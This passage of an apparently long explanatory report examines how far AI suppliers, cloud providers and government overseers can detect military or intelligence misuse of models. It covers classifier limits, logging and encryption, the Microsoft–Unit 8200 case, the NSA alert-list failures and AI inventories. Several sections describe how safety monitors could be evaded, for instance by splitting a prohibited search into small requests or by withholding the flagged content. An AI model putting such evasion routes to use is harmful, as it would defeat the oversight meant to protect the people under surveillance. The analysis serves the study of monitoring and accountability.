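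### OpenAI keeps its own safety stack

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth publicly ordered Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. They prohibit using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions like those in "social credit" systems. OpenAI runs the safety stack itself, supplies the models only through a cloud, and promises to keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". It says this setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

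If the system works as described, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic can. But OpenAI does not say in the post whether its staff can read prompts, how long the logs are kept, or whether a warning can leave the classified network. These details determine what the company can verify. If a classifier scored each prompt but reported only to the department, for example, OpenAI would know little more than Anthropic does.

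The contract's wording makes the task harder, because a classifier enforcing its terms would have to recognize legal authority and intention as well as suspicious words. The contract permits all lawful purposes but prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A clause added in March prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

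Some violations would be fairly easy to catch. If an official asked the model to build files on named American protesters from purchased location data, the prompt itself would contain most of the evidence. The pattern of requests can also provide evidence. If a program sends thousands of targeting questions an hour and acts on each answer within a second, no human is reviewing the answers. Whoever runs the service could see the volume and timing of the requests, but not necessarily what the program did with the answers.

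Other violations would look like ordinary work. An analyst might upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones were repeatedly near each other. The same request could serve a lawful search for foreign spies or a prohibited search for dissidents at home. To tell them apart, the classifier would need information about whose phones they were, how the government obtained the data, and what authority the analyst was working under. Those facts may be in a file that neither the classifier nor OpenAI's staff can access. A user could also divide the work into small requests that each look harmless. To detect that, someone would have to keep the requests and compare them across sessions, and perhaps across compartments.

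Weapons raise a similar difficulty, because the important step may come after the model has answered. If the model ranks ten targets, an officer might study the list for an hour, or another program might send it straight to a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only arrangement rules out. That argument is persuasive for a weapon that has to work without a radio link. A weapon that keeps its link could in principle receive instructions from a model in a distant data center, so the contract and the staff would have to prevent that use.

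Even a good classifier would leave people with a lot of checking. Suppose a service handles 200,000 prompts a day, of which 20 cross a red line. If the classifier catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other prompts, cleared reviewers would have about 1,018 alarms to check, fewer than 2 percent of them real. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more violations. To judge an alarm, reviewers would often need to know the purpose of the request, which the need-to-know rule could prevent them from learning.

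OpenAI says it is "confident" that the department cannot use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the architecture only gives OpenAI a fair chance of noticing open or repeated violations, and only if its staff can read the alarms. The company also says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms and that later changes in law would not loosen them, but both protections depend on someone finding the violation.

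### Google's employees and Google's answer

In April 2026, Google agreed to provide its models for classified work. Employees who objected wrote in a letter that misuse could occur without their knowledge. The company replied that it was providing access on its own infrastructure through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Accounts of the deal therefore conflict on whether Google can see how the military uses its models.

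Both statements could be true. A company that hosts a model can more easily record requests than one that hands over the weights. But the separation that Impact Level 6 requires could mean that a few cleared Google employees can inspect the logs, while the letter's signers and most of the engineers who trained the model see nothing. The contract or encryption might also keep the contents from the staff who run the machines. Google's answer establishes where the model runs, but not who can read the prompts or who would hear about a misuse.

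### What the released contracts add

The public has had some chance to check these accounts since September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents concern agreements the department made in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

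Under all four agreements, the companies may receive test datasets for military tasks, along with briefings on missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the department on how their models perform, advise it on strategy and forecast risks from future models. The test data could be quite useful, because a company that can't see an analyst's prompts could still find some faults by running its model on realistic military questions. But it would miss problems that arise only in live use, such as a change of terrain or a user who trusts the model too much.

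Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessment. Access to prompts would help a supplier repair its model, but an outside check would still be necessary because a company that learned of a serious fault might not want its customer or the public to know.

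OpenAI's February 27 amendment provides for the company's engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. These engineers might learn things that no classifier could detect, such as whether officers check the model's suggestions before acting on them. But they would also be there to help the military use the model, which may make them reluctant to report misuse.

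The amendment contains a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. Any rights behind OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines would probably be in that section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google or xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because OpenAI's contract is the only one for classified networks that the government has released, and it still has to give The Intercept the equivalent documents for the others.

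The government cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy to justify redactions for some products added to the contracts after 2025. So even a reader with a Top Secret clearance might need a company's consent, or a legal right of access, to see the full terms.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The government did release one passage, which caused an argument about whether it should have. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes contract document P00003, which defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". On February 6, both sides signed a separate form recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

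OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. The department's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial is narrower, since it would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase.

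The government's conflicting accounts of the document make the matter harder to settle. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said days afterward that it was not the final version. The signed form doesn't resolve the question, because a draft and a final text could have shared the same number. The executed version of P00003 would resolve it. The government has promised to produce that version but hasn't given a date.

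A government can have good reason to request fewer refusals. The disease-control agency's trouble with Claude shows that safeguards for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, and Claude Gov was also a specially tailored model. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards, but it could also mean a model that answers more questions while a separate classifier checks for prohibited uses. That arrangement would rely more on the classifier, because users who met fewer refusals would have less reason to contact the company. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government redacted the section's text.

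## What does encryption keep from the provider of a cloud or AI service?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Google says it serves the military from its own infrastructure, but a company that owns every machine in a data center may still be unable to read what its customers store there. How much encryption hides from a provider depends on where the data is at the time and who holds the key.

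### Who holds the keys

Cloud companies routinely encrypt data stored on a disk (at rest) or crossing a network (in transit). OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists AES-256, a standard cipher, for data at rest and TLS, the protocol that secures web browsing, for data in transit. Data in use, which software is working on in a computer's memory, is harder to protect because ordinary software can work only on readable data. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, can shield this data even from the machine's owner.

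If the provider holds the key, encryption protects a customer from a thief who steals a disk, but not from the provider. By default, Microsoft uses its own keys to encrypt what customers store with AI models on Azure, its cloud platform, but customers can add a key that they manage. A customer can usually lock Microsoft out by withdrawing that key, but until then Azure's software must be able to use it for the service to work. A customer who never wants Microsoft to have readable data must encrypt files before uploading them and not share the key. That works for an archive but not for most AI services, because a program can't transcribe a phone call, for example, without the unencrypted audio.

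Who holds the encryption keys also determines whom an overseer has to ask. A regulator with a legal order against the cloud company gets readable files if the company has the key. If only the customer has it, the regulator gets encrypted files and needs help from the customer, the organization under investigation, to read them.

### One prompt, from the keyboard and back

Suppose an analyst asks a model on a commercial cloud to summarize ten intercepted messages, which the software retrieves from a restricted library. The table shows where the text goes and where a content classifier could read it.

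| Stage | Condition of the text | Could a classifier read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst's computer | Readable | Yes, if the agency runs one there |
| Network to the provider | Encrypted | No, though the size and timing of the traffic are visible |
| Provider's servers, before the model | Readable, with the ten messages added | Yes, and it could block the request |
| Inside the model | Numbers in the processor's memory | Not a text classifier, though a monitor could read the model's activations |
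| Provider's servers, after the model | Readable | Yes, and it could block the answer |
| Network back to the analyst | Encrypted | No |
| Stored log, if there is one | Encrypted | Only with the key |

Encryption alone therefore rarely prevents a company that hosts a model from checking prompts automatically. On Azure, Microsoft scores prompts and answers for harmful content as they pass through. If its software detects signs of repeated misuse, it may select a sample of these exchanges for review, usually by another AI model first. Authorized employees can then use secured workstations to retrieve individual flagged exchanges, with a manager's approval.

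As with Claude Gov, the company that built the model may see none of this. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure but does not pass the prompts to OpenAI. Other contractors may also handle readable text. When customers use OpenAI's own service through its American or European addresses, the network company Cloudflare decrypts the traffic before it reaches the model. These are commercial arrangements. A classified service would use different contractors, but an ordinary model would still need the prompt to be readable somewhere in order to answer it.

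### Missing keys, promises and missing records

When a cloud company tells an inspector it "can't see" a customer's prompts, it may mean that it lacks the key, that it has promised not to look, or that it kept no record. The inspector's options depend on which is true. The customer can supply the key or release the company from its promise, and a court may be able to override the promise, but nobody can recover a log the company never made.

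By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. The customer then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, so an agency with this option would largely be monitoring its own compliance.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features, such as file storage, hold data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for some models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff can then read flagged exchanges. Zero retention covers only the customer's content, not usage statistics or billing records.

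Live classifiers keep working under zero retention, but they can't compare a prompt with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately, while some serious risks appear only across several. A prohibited search split into small requests could therefore go undetected.

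OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's software must still be able to read the content, but its staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share the content behind it. This arrangement suits a customer that wants to catch violations by its own users, such as a bank with a dishonest employee. If the bank itself, or an intelligence agency, were breaking the terms, it would hold the evidence of its own violation and could choose not to share it.

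Microsoft similarly lets approved customers opt out of having their prompts stored and reviewed by people, though automated checks may continue. It warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. A customer can confirm in its account settings that logging is off. An inspector with access to the account could check the same setting before spending months asking for logs.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

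The best-documented test of what a provider can learn without opening a customer's files comes from Israel. In early 2025, the Guardian and other outlets reported how heavily the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft during the war in Gaza. Microsoft ran an internal review and hired an outside firm, and the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

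Those limits were real, but the next allegation concerned Microsoft's own servers. On August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation, titled *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* in +972 Magazine, based on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had reportedly stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customized area of Azure. Three intelligence sources said the archive had been used to help plan airstrikes. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May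 that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The investigators had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. They had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms of service by storing the surveillance data in Azure.

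#### What the business records could show

A cloud company has to know who is paying, how much storage they rent and in which country, and which services they use. According to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, internal Microsoft data had tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. A signals intelligence unit that rents a huge amount of storage and uses translation software is probably storing intercepted communications. Emails between engineers and the customer could reveal more.

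The volume of storage is limited evidence of what was stored. The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Dutch servers in July 2025, which +972 Magazine equates to about 200 million hours of audio. That conversion implies a bit rate of about 128 kilobits per second. At the 64 kilobits of standard digital telephone audio, the same space would hold 400 million hours. It could equally well hold drone video or office backups. Dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the total did not show how much belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later put the call archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, in a passage reproduced in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*.

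Microsoft could not tell from storage bills whose voices were on the recordings or whether a particular call led to an airstrike. Its inquiry therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the most serious allegation, which still rests on the journalists' intelligence sources.

#### Which barrier was at work

Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He attributed this limit to a promise, and neither his message nor the company's final summary mentions encryption. Unit 8200 may have held its own keys to the stored audio, but if Azure's AI services transcribed or translated any of the calls, Microsoft's software must have had those recordings in readable form.

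Cloud companies have good reason to keep such a promise. One that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation would soon lose customers such as hospitals and banks, and its most secretive customers would encrypt everything before uploading it. But the promise never covered Microsoft's own bills and emails, so it can't explain why the May review missed what the September review found.

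The reviewers in September had a more specific question to answer, because the Guardian had raised what Microsoft in August called "additional and precise allegations". Someone told to look for phone recordings in the Netherlands will read a storage bill differently from someone asked whether a customer has done anything wrong. Microsoft's staff had been watching the unit's storage for years, but for another purpose. According to +972 Magazine, internal documents in 2023 valued the partnership at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years and noted that the unit hoped to store ten times as much data.

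Some employees may also have known more than head office did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of the Israeli office was leaving after headquarters investigated whether the office had been fully open about the ministry's use of Azure, and that several managers responsible for governance had left too. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes a review of how reliably the office reported to headquarters. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. If they are right, Microsoft's leaders missed more because of poor internal reporting than because of encryption.

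Secrecy law may also have played a part. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company is reexamining how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. An employee with an Israeli clearance could learn what a customer was doing but be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States. Microsoft does not say in the summary whether this happened. It does announce an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse and closer review of national security contracts before it signs them.

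#### After the data moved

The summary did not change September's factual findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that it also did not establish exactly what the military had stored or how it had used the material. By then it was probably too late to find out from Microsoft's servers, because the unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report.

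Microsoft may have made it easier for the ministry to move its data. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, using screenshots from whistleblowers inside the company. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the council alleges that Microsoft greatly raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once, and that the transfer began on August 7, eight days before the formal review. Microsoft said that moving the data was the customer's choice and "in no way impeded our investigation". That may be true, since its investigation was never going to open the files, but a European regulator with the power to demand them would have found them gone. The Irish regulator said at the time that it was assessing the complaint.

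Microsoft's decision also did not necessarily end the surveillance. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud, and Globes reports that Israeli defense units have since shifted much of their computing to Amazon and Google, whose contracts are believed to make it harder for them to cut off the government. A provider that acts on what it learns about a customer can thus lose both the customer and its ability to see what the customer does. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that losing the service could harm Israel's security, because the army used it to catch conversations about planned attacks.

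Microsoft's records confirmed parts of the story after reporters had supplied it, and insiders have continued to provide leads. On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups used evidence from a whistleblower to ask the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over a smartphone app that Palestinians use to request Israeli permits (i24NEWS, *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians*, 2026). Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that, according to the groups, technical logs show the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions running on Microsoft's Dutch servers. Such logs can show which data center runs a function, but the regulator would need access to the data itself, or the ministry's cooperation, to learn what Israel does with it.

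## Can overseers inside government find out what AI is in use?

An inspector general can demand the kind of files that Microsoft's investigators did not open, and a senator on the right committee can question the officials who run a program. Both need to know that the program exists before they can use those powers, so they depend on being admitted to the compartments where AI systems run and on someone keeping an accurate list of the systems.

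### How compartments restrict people with clearances

Officials admit each person to a compartment by briefing them on the program. Only a few committee leaders and senior staff normally qualify for a briefing on a waived special access program.

The few overseers who are briefed can't easily use what they learn. A legislator who learns at a briefing that a model now ranks targets can't ask a colleague outside the compartment whether its error rate sounds high. She may also be unable to see what is happening in other programs. If six programs use versions of the same model and different people oversee each one, each group may think a fault they all share is limited to its own program.

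Federal law similarly lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

The President's Surveillance Program, which George W. Bush authorized after the September 11 attacks, shows how few people an administration may tell about a secret program. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, the National Security Agency (NSA) gave legislators and their staff about 49 briefings between October 2001 and January 2007. Only 17 of these came before newspapers revealed part of the program in December 2005. The rate rose from about one briefing every three months to more than two a month after that. Former NSA director Michael Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings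 suggested stopping the program, but the people he briefed had little chance to check what he told them. Until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court who knew of the program.

GAO's powers are weaker at the intelligence agencies. The law lets the head of GAO sue an agency that withholds records, except when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, agencies should cooperate with GAO in general, but intelligence collection and analytical techniques are normally kept out of GAO's reviews. An agency could plausibly call a model that sorts intercepted messages an analytical technique.

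### The NSA's alert list

The NSA's handling of Americans' telephone records shows that oversight can go wrong even when overseers have access. The software involved was much simpler than a modern AI model, since it only compared telephone numbers with a list. The public learned the details in September 2013, when the government released the court records.

In May 2006 the surveillance court allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Most of the records were about people the FBI was not investigating, so the court restricted how the NSA could use them. An analyst could search them only if there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number the search started from was linked to one of several terrorist groups.

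Each day, software compared the incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. It notified the agency's staff if, for example, a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American one. If a listed number had already met the legal standard, the software could also trace its contacts through the archive automatically. For any other number, staff had to decide whether it met the standard before anyone could trace its contacts there.

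In August 2006 the NSA told the court that the list contained only foreign numbers that had met the standard and domestic numbers that the court had approved or that were in direct contact with a qualifying foreign number. The government gave the court a similar description in every later report through December 2008, but it had been wrong from the start. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) records that on January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 percent, had met the standard. The software had been checking thousands of unapproved numbers against the telephone records every day for more than two years, which the court's rules prohibited.

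The NSA even misreported the size of the list. In December 2008 it reported 27,090 numbers, but that figure came from a separate table of numbers approved for searching, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). Anyone who compared the reports with the actual list would have had a good chance of finding the problem without special understanding of the software.

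#### How the false description survived

The error arose from how NSA staff read the court's order, which restricted access to "archived data". They took the phrase to mean records already stored in the database that analysts searched. On that reading, the software could compare any number with records that were still arriving. The agency's lawyers approved procedures based on this reading the day after the court issued its first order, though they stressed that analysts had to apply the legal standard before searching the archive.

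The court said this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided where and when to store the records, so it could have avoided the restriction by searching them before filing them.

The false report required more than a misreading of the order. On August 12, 2006, a managing attorney at the NSA drafted the first description of the alert list, apparently in the mistaken belief that every number on it had met the standard. He asked his colleagues to make sure the draft was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operational side knew that the list had an approved part and an unapproved part. He let the description stand because he thought it was legally correct, since nobody could trace contacts in the archive from an unapproved number. Later reports repeated the text.

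Several other people could have caught the mistake. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave the court a list of employees who knew, or may have known, since May 2006 that the alert list included unapproved numbers. Five of them, including two lawyers, were also on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports. Alexander cautioned that this did not prove they had read the reports.

The formal overseers missed it too. The court asked why, and the government's answers are summarized here.

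| Overseer | What it checked | Why it missed the alert list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA's general counsel | Procedures, training and reports to the court | Its lawyers thought the order covered only the archive |
| NSA's inspector general | Management controls and known violations | Operational staff had indicated that the listed numbers were approved |
| NSA's compliance office | Analysts' searches | It concentrated on the archive |
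| Department of Justice | The program as a whole, in at least eight earlier sessions | Nobody appears to have raised the subject |
| Surveillance court | Written reports and testimony from the government | It relied on the government's description |

The inspector general's office came closest to uncovering the problem early. In April 2006, before the first order, it suggested that the order explain how the alert process worked, but the operational staff did not adopt the suggestion. A paragraph of explanation might have exposed the disagreement over "archived data" before the collection began.

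Justice Department lawyers found the error on January 9, 2009, when they asked about the alert list during a briefing at the NSA. They sent a follow-up question the same day, received confirmation on January 14 and told the court on January 15. The NSA then tried to repair the process but loaded the wrong list, and it shut the process down on January 24.

#### A system nobody fully understood

Alexander also told the court that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Other violations support his statement. Over five days in April 2008, analysts searched the telephone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that the agency had not checked against the standard. There were 31 of these analysts, and they did not realize which records they were searching. The agency retrained them and changed the software to make analysts confirm that they wanted access.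 One analyst then failed to install the new version, and two others searched with 280 unapproved numbers despite the changes.

A separate tool had also been searching the records since May 2006. It showed analysts how many contacts a number had and when the number had been active, but it combined the court-controlled records with data the NSA had collected under other rules. Its summaries did not identify the source. An analyst could therefore break the court's rules by running an ordinary query in the tool.

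On March 2, 2009, the court concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying. It let the collection continue but barred analysts from searching the records without its approval in each case. They could search without approval only when there was an imminent threat to life, and the government then had to notify the court by the end of the next business day. The court also refused to accept new software as proof that the agency had solved the problem, because earlier fixes had failed.

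The practical harm is harder to establish. The NSA examined all 275 reports it had issued from the program and found none in which analysts had traced contacts from a number that was unapproved at the time. In one case, an unapproved number triggered an alert, an official then approved the number, and the resulting report gave the FBI 11 new numbers. These are the agency's own findings, and they don't show how often an alert influenced an analyst without leading to a report.

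### How much did the compartments matter?

Alexander had ordered a full review of the system, and NSA (2009) reported the results in June. The reviewers diagrammed the whole system, divided it into eight main components and 248 smaller ones, and compared them with 93 legal requirements. They found nine new areas of concern. One was a database of individual call records that the compliance office had never audited because it did not know the database existed until January 2009. Audits of past searches then found no improper use of the database.

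The reviewers blamed several causes, including the system's complexity and a lack of shared understanding among the technical, operational, legal and oversight staff. They also said oversight had focused more on how analysts used the records than on what the software was doing. Their summary of the causes does not mention compartments, though an agency might be slow to blame its own secrecy rules.

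Compartments restricted some of the evidence, and the NSA had to lift those restrictions from several documents for the court's inquiry, including the inspector general's September 2006 study of the program's controls. But the study would not have corrected the court's mistake, because the inspector general had relied on the same false assurance about the list. The people who wrote, reviewed and received the reports already had access to the program, so carelessness explains the false description better than compartments do. A draft went uncorrected, its readers did not compare it with the procedures, and the agency reused it for more than two years. Complexity better explains why analysts searched the records without knowing it.

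Secrecy probably did more damage earlier. The NSA had developed an alert process before the court began supervising the collection, and then adapted it to the new rules. Before the court's order, it had also given about 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center access to a database containing search results, and nobody changed that arrangement to comply. If more outsiders had known about the system while the agency was building it, one of them might have asked how it would separate data governed by different rules. Secrecy also meant the court heard only from the government, so no opposing lawyer could ask to see the list.

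The review did not find every problem. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), submitted that August, acknowledged "several serious instances of non-compliance". In September the NSA told the court about more mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the litigation for an online archive of court cases.

The NSA could eventually draw its diagram because engineers had specified what each component should do. An agency using a language model could draw a similar diagram of the software around it, showing which databases the model can search and where its answers go. It would not explain the model's answers, but it could reveal a forbidden connection to a database, provided somebody already knew that the agency was using the model.

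### What civilian agencies have to list

An AI inventory lists the systems an agency uses or plans to use and describes their purposes. President Trump ordered agencies to prepare inventories in December 2020, and Congress required them by law two years later. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces new text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

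The entries also show how far each project had progressed. Of the 282 generative uses, 84 were at the first stage, in which an agency has described a need and set broad requirements. An auditor could therefore ask about testing before a system was in use. That would have been useful at the NSA, where the inspector general's early question about the alert list had no effect.

The current rules, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, require agencies to update their inventories at least once a year and publish a version of them. Agencies must also identify "high-impact" uses, such as those that could affect people's privacy or access to certain benefits. They must assess the effects of each high-impact use before deploying the AI, and publish a summary of any waiver from the safety requirements.

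Inventory totals depend partly on definitions. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance had clarified what counted as research and development. A lower total therefore may not mean that an agency uses less AI. Inventory entries also describe uses without showing that the systems work, so overseers still have to ask for error rates.

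The Department of Defense is exempt from the public inventory, so GAO left it out of the count. The 2020 order also covered only unclassified and nonsensitive uses, so a civilian agency could leave out a secret system and still comply.

Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, published before the Biden administration finished its rules for AI in "national security systems," warned that this legal category might cover anything from military targeting to immigration enforcement. An agency that put a border-screening tool in the category could avoid the civilian rules even if most of the tool was unclassified.

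Public documents can also leave out AI even when no exemption applies. The FBI uses AI to process and score tips from phone calls, the web and social media, but its published privacy assessment of the system did not mention AI. Its readers would have had no reason to ask how often the software gave an urgent tip a low score.

Just Security proposed that agencies file inventories of their national security systems with the Department of Defense or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each entry would record what the agency had designed the system to do, what staff actually used it for, what data went in and came out, and why the agency considered it a national security system. Officials could keep the full entries classified and release what they safely could. The inventories would give a cleared inspector a starting point without requiring officials to publish a list of military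 capabilities.

### Do the 2024 rules still apply?

The government adopted part of this approach in October 2024. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set policy for defense and intelligence agencies, and a separate framework contained the detailed rules. The framework banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks, according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's analysis, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

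The framework also told agencies to inventory their high-impact uses each year, including those under waivers, and to report the list to the president's national security adviser. The public had no right to see the list, and an assistant that only summarized reports might not have been on it. But an inspector general with access to the list could have learned of a system without first hearing about it from the people who ran it.

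Those duties no longer apply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". An agency's internal rules may stay in force a little longer, because agency heads are to revise them after new guidance appears.

The 2026 memorandum does not itself require an inventory. It orders the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy, to issue a new governance policy within 90 days, by September 3. That policy must include reporting requirements and follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Since the civilian rules require an annual inventory, the new policy could restore one, perhaps in a broader form than before. It could also require much less, since the memorandum does not specify what agencies must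 report or to whom. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the rules may be secret.

EPIC objects that the memorandum has no equivalent of the 2024 framework. The text does lack one, and its general promises to respect civil liberties are a poor substitute for a list of prohibited uses. But EPIC wrote four days after the president signed the memorandum, long before the new policy was due. Any current duty to list national security AI would have to come from that policy or from an agency's own rules.

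### The Pentagon asks its own commands

In February 2026, while threatening to blacklist Anthropic, the Department of Defense was reportedly asking its commands how much they used the company's tools. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* mentions this request without giving its source, and concludes that "even the Pentagon doesn't really know" how its staff use such models. The department's leaders did have some information, as Under Secretary Emil Michael had named Indo-Pacific Command as "probably one of the premier users".

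Officials planning to replace a supplier would want recent details even if they had a good inventory, so the request alone doesn't prove that anyone had lost track of Claude. Still, Claude was then the only frontier model on the department's classified networks, which should have made it one of the easier systems to track. The companies running the cloud presumably had usage totals for billing, but those totals would not show whether a command was using the model to summarize reports or plan strikes.

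The answers mattered because people familiar with the dispute expected replacing Claude to take three months or longer. Operators would have to rework the data they fed into the model, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used it, and test whether the new model behaved as expected. They could not plan this work properly without knowing which tasks depended on Claude. An overseer would need the same information to ask whether anyone had tested the model for those tasks.

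The June memorandum gives the department another reason to keep such a list. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, including subcontractors. To comply, an agency has to know whose models its contractors have installed. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

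## Does secrecy make a model harder to interpret and test?

An inspector who knows which model a command uses, and for what, still has to find out whether it works. She can study its internal workings, test it from the outside, or do both. Secrecy can make this harder by dividing what she needs among different people and stopping anyone from bringing it together, though it doesn't make the model's workings more complicated.

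### What the work requires

Interpretability researchers run a model on chosen inputs and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They look for patterns in the activations that match something recognizable, such as the outline of a truck, then change the numbers to see whether the answer changes. The weights are therefore of limited use to them without suitable inputs, such as the Secret footage for the hypothetical launcher-spotting tool.

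Testers can measure how often a model is wrong without access to its weights, but they need realistic inputs and the correct answers. Training records also help, because a model may score misleadingly well on images it saw in training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testers need versions of a model without its safeguards to learn the worst it could do if those safeguards failed.

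| What the work needs | What can remove it | Who goes without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and activations | Trade secrecy | Most agency testers and outside auditors |
| Weights of a version trained on secrets | Classification | Most of the supplier's staff |
| Training records | Trade secrecy for the original model, classification for later military training | The agency for the first, the supplier for the second |
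| Realistic inputs | Classification | The supplier and outside researchers |
| Correct answers | Compartments | Even cleared testers, if the answers come from another program |
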